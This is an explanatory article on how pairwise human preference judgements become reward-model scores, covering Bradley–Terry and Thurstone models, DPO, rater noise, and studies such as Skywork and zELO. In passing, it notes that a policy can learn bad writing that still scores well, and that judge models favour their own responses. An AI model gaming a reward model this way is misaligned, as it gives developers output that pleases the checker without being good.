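# Converting pairwise human preference judgements into graded scores for reward modelling

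## From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which responses are better. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as how good a poem is. For tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding, they now often train against automatic checks. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described earlier in 2022.

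The people who judge the responses are raters (also called annotators, workers or labellers). They usually make comparisons, each of which is a judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better, or that they tie. Training needs a score for each response, such that the difference between two scores reflects people's preference between the responses. These scores have to be inferred from the comparisons, using assumptions about raters that do not always hold.

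### One prompt, two poems

In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two chatbots' answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem, the goldfish finds new joys every day in its small round bowl. In the other, it has three seconds of memory, so every lap feels new. If a rater picks the second poem, the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but usually not the rater's reasons.

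Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a neural network that outputs a score for any prompt and response. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a single number. Suppose the untrained network gives the joy poem 0.5 and the memory poem 0.2. The rater preferred the memory poem, so the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise that poem's score relative to the other. The size of the adjustment depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. After training on enough pairs, the network can also score poems that no rater has read.

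The last step trains the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the word choices in high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and the policy can otherwise learn to produce bad writing that still scores well.

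Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, did this with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. To save time they had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Those comparisons are far from independent. When the team shuffled them together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together. (A ranked list also cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so this way of collecting data hides any that the rater would have produced pair by pair.)

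Raters' habits can pass through the reward model to the language model trained with it. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. The raters may then have favoured hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

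Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out. If the aim is a high score minus a penalty for drift, the best possible policy has an exact formula, and one can turn the formula round to read the score off the policy:

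$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of giving that response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If training has doubled the probability of the memory poem and halved that of the joy poem, the implied gap between their scores is $\beta(\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2})$, or about $1.39\beta$. DPO adjusts the policy to widen such gaps in favour of the responses that raters chose. It became common in late 2023, and it is simpler and cheaper to run than the full procedure. It learns from the same comparisons, so it offers no protection against bad ones.

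### Why raters compare

People are poor at scoring responses directly, for example with marks out of ten. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's judgements of video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and equally useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. Comparing responses is also much easier than writing a good one from scratch, another task developers might pay people to do.

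Scores given one at a time also need a shared standard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a very large dataset using both human raters and judge models, which are language models that compare responses in place of a person. They acknowledged that scoring responses individually had worked better elsewhere, but they used comparisons because they saw no practical way to get people and models to use the same scale.

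A comparison does not record how much better the preferred response is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a risky style of answer is good nine times in ten and harmful the tenth time, while a cautious style is always mediocre. A good answer scores 1 and a mediocre one 0. If a harmful answer scores −5, the risky style averages 0.4 and the policy should adopt it. If a harmful answer scores −20, the risky style averages −1.1 and the policy should avoid it. Raters who prefer good answers to mediocre ones and mediocre answers to harmful ones would make the same comparisons in both cases.

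A comparison also gives no information about anything outside the pair. The preferred response may be wrong, only less so than the other. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from pairs in which both responses are incorrect, but the data don't mark those pairs. For the same reason, the scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, so they shifted the scores to make responses written by their own raters average 0. Raters also don't compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer to a tax question. Adding a different constant for each prompt would therefore be consistent with every judgement, so any meaning the scores have across prompts comes from the network rather than the raters.

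### Two routes to a score

There are two quite different ways to convert comparisons into scores, and methods that suit one often do not work for the other.

One approach starts from a fixed set of responses. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, so if twenty raters judge every pair, the developer has 900 judgements from which to fit ten scores. If nineteen raters prefer A to B and one prefers B, the one vote stands out as a possible mistake, and if the same rater disagrees with the others on many pairs, the developer can begin to estimate that rater's competence. Public chatbot leaderboards work in a similar way, except that they score whole models instead of responses. This approach scores only the items in the set, so it can't score the new text that a policy writes at every step of training.

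The other route is to train a network on a great many pairs and use it to score anything, as in the goldfish example. Liu and colleagues at Skywork collected 40 million pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them. Pairs are rarely judged more than once, however. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons because of cost. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed to measure disagreement, so it could use only the small part of one dataset that had two or more judgements per pair.

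With one judgement per pair, the network must infer the strength of a preference from other, similar pairs. If raters choose the livelier of two poems in 80 per cent of such cases, the network learns to score livelier poems moderately higher. Pooling judgements in this way makes the method work and averages out some random mistakes. It also makes individual mistakes very hard to find, because each pair has no second vote to check the first against, and the two responses may not appear in any other comparison that could contradict it. When the trained network's scores contradict a rater's judgement, the rater may have slipped, the network may be wrong, or the two responses may be about equally good.

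Testing on fresh comparisons does not settle the matter, because those contain mistakes too. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. When the team trained reward models on four fifths of the raters, the models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and the remaining raters' choices with 69.6 per cent. Either mistakes or differences in taste could produce this level of agreement between raters. If every rater picks the better response independently, and with the same probability on every pair, 72.6 per cent agreement means that each rater is wrong about one time in six. If raters instead make no mistakes, but are unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split by taste on the other 55 per cent, they agree 72.5 per cent of the time. Distinguishing these cases would require repeated judgements of the same pairs.

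Mistakes that many raters share are worse, because pooling doesn't remove them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If enough raters do this, the network learns to give confident answers higher scores, and it will do well for this when tested on more comparisons from the same raters. To address this, the Skywork team kept a smaller set of pairs that people had checked under a strict protocol, using a search engine for factual claims and running any code. They then looked for pairs on which their reward model and the checked labels disagreed. This gives the developer a standard outside the bulk data, though it helps most where there are facts to check.

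### Why judgements conflict

Papers often call every conflict between judgements "noise". At least four different things produce it:

- Chance error is a slip, such as a misread line or a wrong click, that the same rater would correct on a second look.
- Low competence means that the rater lacks the knowledge or takes too little care to tell which response is better, and so goes wrong again and again on pairs of that kind.
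- An unstable opinion belongs to a careful rater who has no settled view, and who would answer differently on another day or with the responses laid out differently.
- A real difference of values exists when two raters both judge carefully and consistently and simply want different things from a response.

Any of these could make two raters disagree about the goldfish. The dataset would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ greatly. Christiano and colleagues dealt with slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. That assumption is reasonable for wrong clicks but makes no sense for a rater who dislikes sentimental poems and says so every time. Giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the rest is a sensible response to incompetence, but it discounts a minority's opinion when the disagreement is about values.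 In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues observe that the standard model makes no such distinctions, because it assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences.

### Win rates and judge models

Developers also use comparisons after training to check whether it worked. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters or judge models prefer a model's response to a reference model's. A win rate means little unless the reference model is named. The largest InstructGPT model won 85 per cent of the time against GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, and 71 per cent against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Flaws in the judgements also affect the win rate. If the raters who supplied the training data also test the model, any shared preference for confident answers will raise its win rate.

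Judge models now do much of this work, largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a judge model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data has high noise and low bias, and data from judge models has the reverse. A judge model therefore makes fewer erratic choices than a crowd of raters, but it tends to repeat its errors, so asking it twenty times will not expose them. One known bias is that language models tend to favour their own responses over other models'.

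Judge models dominate evaluation, and Lambert recommends them as the first thing to try for anyone new to preference training, but they have not replaced human raters. Some research finds that the best results come from having people judge the hard cases and models judge the rest. The large AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the proportions of human and model judgements they use for their latest models are not public.

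## Fitting a score to each response

Methods for computing scores rely on disagreement between raters. If every rater preferred A to B and B to C, the comparisons would give the order of the three responses but no distances between them. If 80 per cent preferred A to B and only 55 per cent preferred B to C, it would be reasonable to put A well above B and B just above C. Turning these percentages into distances requires a model of how the disagreement arises. Nearly all work on reward models uses either the Bradley–Terry model or a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

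### Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, studied how people compare weights, shades of grey, handwriting and children's drawings. He supposed that a handwriting sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter around a typical value in a normal distribution (a bell curve), and this typical value is the sample's score. On each occasion the rater prefers the sample that happens to make the better impression, so the worse one sometimes wins. In modern notation,

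$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\,\tau_A\tau_B}}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the spreads of the impressions, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The correlation $\rho$ is positive if, for example, a rater in a generous mood thinks better of both samples.

This formula has too many unknowns for most purposes, so Thurstone described a series of simpler versions. In the simplest, all samples have the same spread and the correlation is zero. If A wins 80 per cent of the time, the gap between A and B is 1.19 times the spread. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling", but reward modelling almost always relies on an equivalent assumption. A joke that half the raters love and half find crass has a much larger spread than a bland sentence, but the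 simplest version gives both the same spread. Thurstone also warned that a group of raters might not produce a bell curve if it was "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features. A group in which some people love sentimental poems and others can't stand them is split this way.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength $\pi$ and makes the odds of preferring A to B equal to the ratio of their strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength, which gives

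$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model in the late 1920s as a way of rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty arguments that lead to the formula. One of the simplest starts from the idea that odds should multiply along a chain. If the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they should be 8 to 1 for A over C. Anyone who accepts this rule for all triples has accepted the Bradley–Terry model.

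Replacing the bell curve in Thurstone's account with the slightly skewed Gumbel distribution also gives Bradley–Terry, because the difference between two independent Gumbel impressions with the same spread follows the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. They differ mainly on pairs where one response nearly always wins. If A beats B 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 99 per cent of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 10,000 comparisons, whereas Thurstone's simple version predicts about once in 600,000. Few datasets could show which is right, and Bradley–Terry is easier to compute.

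### Three responses and thirty comparisons

Suppose raters compare three responses to the same prompt, ten times for each pair. They prefer A to B 8 times, B to C 7 times and A to C 9 times. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. The estimated gaps are log(8/2) = 1.39 for A over B, log(7/3) = 0.85 for B over C and log(9/1) = 2.20 for A over C.

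Three scores cannot match these gaps exactly, because 1.39 and 0.85 add up to 2.23, not 2.20. A least-squares fit chooses the scores whose gaps come closest to the estimates, measured by the sum of squared errors. If the scores must also add up to zero, the answer is easy to work out by hand. Each score is the sum of that response's log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. For A this is (1.39 + 2.20)/3, or 1.19. B's score is (−1.39 + 0.85)/3, or −0.18, and C's is (−0.85 − 2.20)/3, or −1.01. The fit misses each of the three gaps by about 0.01. (The same split into a fitted part and a leftover part is one way to isolate cycles.)

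The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that raters preferred response $i$ to response $j$, the logarithm of that probability is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left[ w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + w_{ji} \log \sigma(s_j - s_i) \right]$$

A computer raises $\ell$ step by step until no small change in the scores improves it. For the thirty comparisons it reaches 1.20, −0.18 and −1.02, almost the same as least squares. Thurstone's simple version, also fitted by least squares, gives 1.00, −0.15 and −0.85, in units of the spread of one response's impressions. Those numbers are smaller because the unit is different. In both models B lies 62 per cent of the way down from A to C, and the predicted win rates are close:

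| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry, least squares | Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood | Thurstone, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| B over C | 70% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| A over C | 90% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.5% |

The close match is weak evidence that the model is right, because ten comparisons per pair leave the gaps very uncertain. The standard error is about 0.8 for the gap of 1.39 and about 1.05 for the gap of 2.20. Extreme percentages give less reliable gaps because changing one vote shifts the log-odds much more at 9 out of 10 than at 5 out of 10. Plain least squares still weights all gaps equally. Thurstone had already proposed weights to correct this, and maximum likelihood accounts for it automatically.

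When maximum likelihood is used to fit a Bradley–Terry model, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 17 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C. If the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on these totals. Suppose the thirty results include a cycle in which B beat A, C beat B and A beat C. Reversing all three results would leave every total and every score unchanged, so the scores don't show which way the cycle ran.

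### The same likelihood inside a network

A reward model uses the same likelihood, with a network supplying the scores. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

This is the negative of $\ell$, averaged over the comparisons, with $r$ in place of $s$. Lambert describes it as the canonical way to implement a reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for training on pairwise preferences.

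In the goldfish example, the rater preferred the memory poem, which started 0.3 points behind the other. The network therefore gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.3), or 43 per cent. Training pushes the two scores apart with a gradient equal in size to the probability the network gave the other outcome, here 57 per cent. If the memory poem had already been 3 points ahead, the gradient would have been only 5 per cent. The loss therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the network gets badly wrong, including pairs where the rater made a mistake.

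Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are an online version of the same calculation. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to its predicted probability of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. If A is at 1.19 and B is at −0.18, with a step size of 0.1, A gains 0.02 for the expected win, while B would gain 0.08 for an upset. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) points out that this rule is stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a fixed step size, so each result moves the ratings slightly towards a better fit. Elo's own first version used the normal curve, but according to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), it did not quite match the equivalent update for Thurstone's model. Elo is convenient when results keep arriving, but it gives recent games more influence and never settles completely. For a fixed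 set of comparisons, it makes more sense to fit all the scores at once.

### What the comparisons leave open

However many comparisons there are, the analyst must choose some features of the scores, such as the zero point. The three-response example set it by making the scores add up to zero. For networks, some developers add a penalty to the loss instead. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a reward model for mathematical reasoning, uses a multiple of $(r(y_w) + r(y_l))^2$. This pulls the average of each pair towards zero but doesn't limit the gap between the two scores, since 50 and −50 add up to zero. It would also pull a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones towards the same average, which is harmless for ranking responses within a prompt but not for comparing them across prompts.

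The scale of the scores is also undetermined when the raters' noise level is unknown. Bradley–Terry measures the gap between two scores in units of rater noise. If careful raters prefer A to B with odds of 4 to 1, the gap is 1.39. If raters with twice as much noise compare the same two responses, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the gap to 0.69. From one group's comparisons alone, nobody can tell whether the responses are close in quality or the raters are careless. Giving each rater a separate noise level, as models of rater competence do, recovers relative noise but still leaves one overall unit to choose. The choice affects later training when developers subtract a drift penalty from the reward, because doubling all the scores then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

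Raters do not compare responses to different prompts, so the zero point of the scores has to be set separately for each prompt. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) states the general rule that each group of responses with no comparisons linking it to the rest needs its own convention for zero. In reward modelling, such a group often contains only two responses.

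Even when comparisons link all the responses, some score gaps are much less certain than others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) analyse this in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each comparison is a wire with a resistance of one unit, and the uncertainty about a gap grows with the resistance between the two responses. Suppose raters compare each pair among A, B and C ten times. The ten comparisons between A and B act as parallel wires with a combined resistance of 1/10. The route through C has a resistance of 2/10, because it runs through two sets of ten wires in a row. Together the two routes have a resistance of 1/15, so the gap between A and B is about as certain as if raters had compared them fifteen times and never used C. The exact figure depends on how lopsided the results are. A response linked to the rest by only one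 comparison gets a poor estimate, however many times raters compare the others.

Unanimous results cause a different problem. If A beats B in all ten comparisons and no chain of comparisons through other responses links them, maximum likelihood has no finite answer, because a larger gap between their scores always fits better. The probability of ten wins is 62 per cent with a gap of 3, 94 per cent with a gap of 5 and 99.95 per cent with a gap of 10. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describes the same problem in terms of fitted probabilities, some of which go to 0 or 1. Finite scores exist exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, a condition Han and colleagues credit to the mathematician Lester Ford. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over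 the other.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adjusts the calculation to favour moderate scores. One simple form adds half a win to each side's count, so ten wins to none becomes 10.5 to 0.5, and the gap in scores is 3.04. Adding a whole win to each side instead gives a gap of 2.40. Both choices are defensible, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them, so the size of a unanimous winner's lead depends partly on the analyst's settings.

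This problem affects most reward-model datasets, because they contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. If the network could give each response any score, it could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two scores in every pair. Usually it can't, because the scores depend on features that many responses share. For example, a network that gives livelier poems higher scores must also fit the pairs in which raters chose the duller poem, so the gap that minimises the loss is finite. A network large enough to memorise individual pairs can still keep widening the gaps, so developers limit the number of passes through the data or penalise large scores.

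### Whether training needs Bradley–Terry at all

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024; ICLR 2025) ask why a model for rating chess players should work for language-model training. Chatbot leaderboards are similar to chess ratings. One leaderboard they cite had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, and the average model took part in over 26,000. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, so the classical method of fitting a separate score to each response won't work here.

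A network avoids this problem by pooling pairs with similar features. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a network trained on the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true rewards up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome. The result also implies that developers who want accurate gaps between rewards should compare responses of fairly similar quality, because when one response is much better than the other, a tiny error in the predicted probability corresponds to a large error in the gap.

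They also explain how Bradley–Terry applies to responses. In their model, each response has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total, without error. The only randomness is in which rater gets the pair. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the choices follow Bradley–Terry. They point out that one can derive the same formula by making the judgement itself random instead. A good Bradley–Terry fit is therefore no evidence that disagreements are mistakes, since perfectly consistent raters with different tastes could produce it too.

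They mainly argue that training may not need the probabilities at all. Reward models are commonly used for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The choice stays the same if the scores change but their order doesn't. The reward model therefore only has to rank the better response higher, and Bradley–Terry is one of several ways to do this.

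This argument holds for best-of-N but not for every kind of training. Reinforcement learning usually maximises an average score, which depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example of the risky and cautious styles, the better choice depended on how low a harmful answer scored, although the order of the answers never changed. Gaps also matter when there is a penalty for drift, because a gain in score is worthwhile only if it exceeds the added penalty.

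Sun and colleagues propose ordinary classification as an alternative. They separate the responses in each pair, label each one as a winner or a loser, and train a classifier to predict the label from that response alone. The classifier's log-odds become the score, which estimates how often a response would win against a typical opponent. Developers can use any standard classifier.

In the three-response example, A won 17 of its 20 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 4. Their log-odds are 1.73, −0.20 and −1.39, which are in the right order but spaced differently from the Bradley–Terry scores. The order can be wrong if responses face different opponents. If a fourth response, D, is compared only with C and wins 9 times out of 10, it matches A's record against C, and Bradley–Terry puts it about level with A. Classification gives D a log-odds of 2.20, well ahead of A, because A's total also includes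 its comparisons with B, a stronger opponent than C. A network that learns from thousands of prompts will average out some of this, but a decent response still counts as a winner when the alternative was awful.

To test the alternatives, researchers ran more than 12,000 experiments. They used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, to write ten responses to every training prompt in two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. Existing reward models, called "golden" models, supplied the true scores. A simulated rater then picked the better of two responses with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true gap between their scores and β is the rater's skill. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong choices from 38 to 5 per cent. The researchers trained small networks with the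 Bradley–Terry loss, the same kind of network as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. Each trained model chose the response it rated best from 500 responses to each test prompt, and the golden model scored that choice.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and their lead grew as the choices got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the choices were wrong. With β at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. If InstructGPT's raters disagreed only through error, they would have been wrong about one time in six, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

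It is surprising that Bradley–Terry did worse than the classifiers here, because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. The classifiers probably handled noisy choices better. But the experiments covered a narrow set of conditions. The simulated raters had no shared biases, no lasting differences of taste and no tendency to make particular kinds of mistake. The trained models were small networks on top of fixed text features from Gemma 2B, whereas developers normally adjust a whole language model. The experiments also tested best-of-N selection, which needs only the order of the scores. They are a good reason to try classification on noisy data, but they do not show that developers could drop Bradley–Terry from reinforcement learning without making the results worse.

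### Comparisons across prompts

The Bradley–Terry formula does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that comparing across prompts would be better. Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. If scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, a rater's accuracy depends only on the product of their skill, β, and the spread of the scores. A simulated rater is right 67.5 per cent of the time when this product is 1, and 84.3 per cent of the time when it is about 3.2. Doubling the spread therefore improves accuracy as much as doubling the rater's skill. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, and the team prove that, under fairly general assumptions, raters choose correctly more often on average when pairs are drawn at random across prompts.

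In their simulations, with 40,000 comparisons and β at 1, random pairs from different prompts also produced better reward models than pairs from the same prompt. To find out why, the team had the golden model rank ten responses to each prompt. When they trained on the two middle responses, comparisons within a prompt often gave the reward model almost no useful information, while comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When they trained on the best and worst responses, the choice of design made little difference. Randomly drawn responses to the same prompt were nearly as similar as the two middle ones, so same-prompt comparisons in ordinary datasets probably have the same weakness.

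This finding is in some tension with the team's theorem about gaps. Wide gaps help raters to get the order right, while close pairs are better for measuring how large a gap is. The team's test depended only on order, so it favoured wide gaps. It also used the golden model instead of human raters, which avoided the main practical difficulty. The model can score a poem and a tax answer and compare the scores, but it is far from clear what a person would be doing if asked which is better. The experiments therefore show the benefit that developers could expect if people could make such comparisons reliably.

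Reward models trained in the usual way still learn something about quality across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by using each of six reward models to select the top 30 per cent of a pool of responses to 378 prompts, then checking the selections against human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each response's score the average score of some separate reference responses to the same prompt. This cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

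The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the part of the scores that this subtraction removed. Yet the three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.33, 0.26 and 0.15 points, on the whole more than the three trained on ratings. Presumably the network learns features, such as accuracy or completeness, that distinguish good answers from bad ones both on the same prompt and across different prompts. Raters never compared answers to different prompts, though, so a developer who relies on such comparisons should check them against something else.

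Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with each prompt's correct average rating, with averages shuffled between prompts, or with no averages. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained without averages. However, the model trained without averages was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1 against 75.3 per cent of pairs correct). A standard benchmark tests only rankings within prompts, so it would have scored this model higher even though it selected worse responses.

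### Fitting first and training second

A developer can also combine the two routes from comparisons to scores by fitting scores to a fixed set of items and then training a network to predict those scores. Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025) do this for search in *zELO*. Their network is a reranker, which scores how relevant a document is to a query so that a search engine can put the best results first. The work comes from ZeroEntropy, a company that sells search tools and licenses the larger of the two resulting models. The comparisons come from judge models, and the task is simpler than judging open-ended responses, but the method shows what developers can do when they can buy many comparisons of the same items.

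The team began with 112,000 public queries and used existing search methods to find 100 candidate documents for each. For every query, they drew two documents at random and asked three large language models which was more relevant. Each model could choose either document or neither, and the team averaged the three answers. They swapped the order of the documents half the time because judge models can favour a document for its position. One pair per query is as sparse as an ordinary preference dataset and far too little data to fit scores for 100 documents.

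They therefore trained a smaller language model to imitate the three judges. Given a query and two documents, it outputs the probability that the judges would prefer one of them. It is cheap enough to run many times on each query. Comparing all 100 documents with one another would still take 4,950 comparisons, so the team ran it on only 400, or about 8 per cent. (The paper puts the share at 0.4 per cent of a table of 10,000 cells, but 400 cells are 4 per cent of such a table.)

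Which 400 pairs are compared matters, for the reasons Han and colleagues give. The team arranged the documents in a random circle, compared each document with its neighbours, and repeated this with three more circles. Every document then appears in eight comparisons, and a short chain of comparisons connects any two documents. In tests against scores from the full table, this design needed fewer comparisons than random pairs and also beat a method that kept choosing the pairs whose current scores were closest.

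Pipitone and colleagues then fitted a score to each document by maximum likelihood, counting a probability of 0.8 as eight tenths of a win. They tried the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and used Thurstone's in the final version. They say that it fitted the data better, without giving figures, and argue that many small sources of noise should add up to a normal distribution.

The only adjustment across queries was to make each query's 100 scores add up to zero, the usual convention for groups with no comparisons between them. A query for which search found fifty excellent documents and a query for which it found none therefore both get an average of zero, and the best of a set of irrelevant documents can receive the same score as a relevant one. This does not matter for ranking one query's results, but it makes the scores a poor guide to whether any result is good enough to show. Comparisons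 within queries could not have supplied a better guide.

In the last stage, the team trained the reranker by ordinary regression on more than five million fitted scores. They gave it a query and a document and penalised the squared difference between its output and the fitted score. The finished reranker can score one document at a time, without the second document that a person or judge model needs to make a comparison.

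The team then ran the procedure again with some corrections. For each query, they looked up the document that human annotators had rated highest. If the reranker had placed it too low, they used the three judge models to compare it with the document ranked just above it, and added the result to the training data. The judge models' results typically matched the human ratings. The paper says elsewhere that the method uses no human annotations, which is true of the first round but not of the finished models.

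On six groups of public benchmarks, the larger model scored higher than rerankers from Cohere and Salesforce. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The lead over the better competitor ranged from 0.017 on legal search to 0.099 on science and engineering. On four private customer datasets, where the company also tested a reranker from Voyage AI, the lead ranged from 0.060 to 0.142.

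These results come from the company that sells the product and compare whole systems that differ in training data, starting model and much else. Pipitone and colleagues do not report training the same reranker on the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Without that test, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from fitting scores first and how much from good judge models and 112,000 varied queries.

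## Ties, strength of preference and ratings

A developer who can collect only one judgement per pair can still learn something about how much better one response is by asking the rater for more than a choice. The rater can say that one response is "slightly better" or "much better", call the pair a tie, or rate each response separately from 1 to 5. These answers add little work because the rater has already read both responses. It is harder to decide what distance between scores a phrase such as "slightly better" stands for.

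### Margins set by hand

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open-weight chat models, describes one well-known approach. Meta's raters picked the better response and then one of four strengths, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. They made more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta then subtracted a margin, $m$, from the score gap in the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

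$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Stronger preferences get larger margins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as one set of margins that Meta tried. Suppose the goldfish poem about memory already scores 1 point more than the one about joy, and the rater called it significantly better. Without a margin, the gradient pushing the two scores apart would be 0.27. With a margin of 3, the loss treats the memory poem as if it were 2 points behind, and the gradient rises to 0.88.

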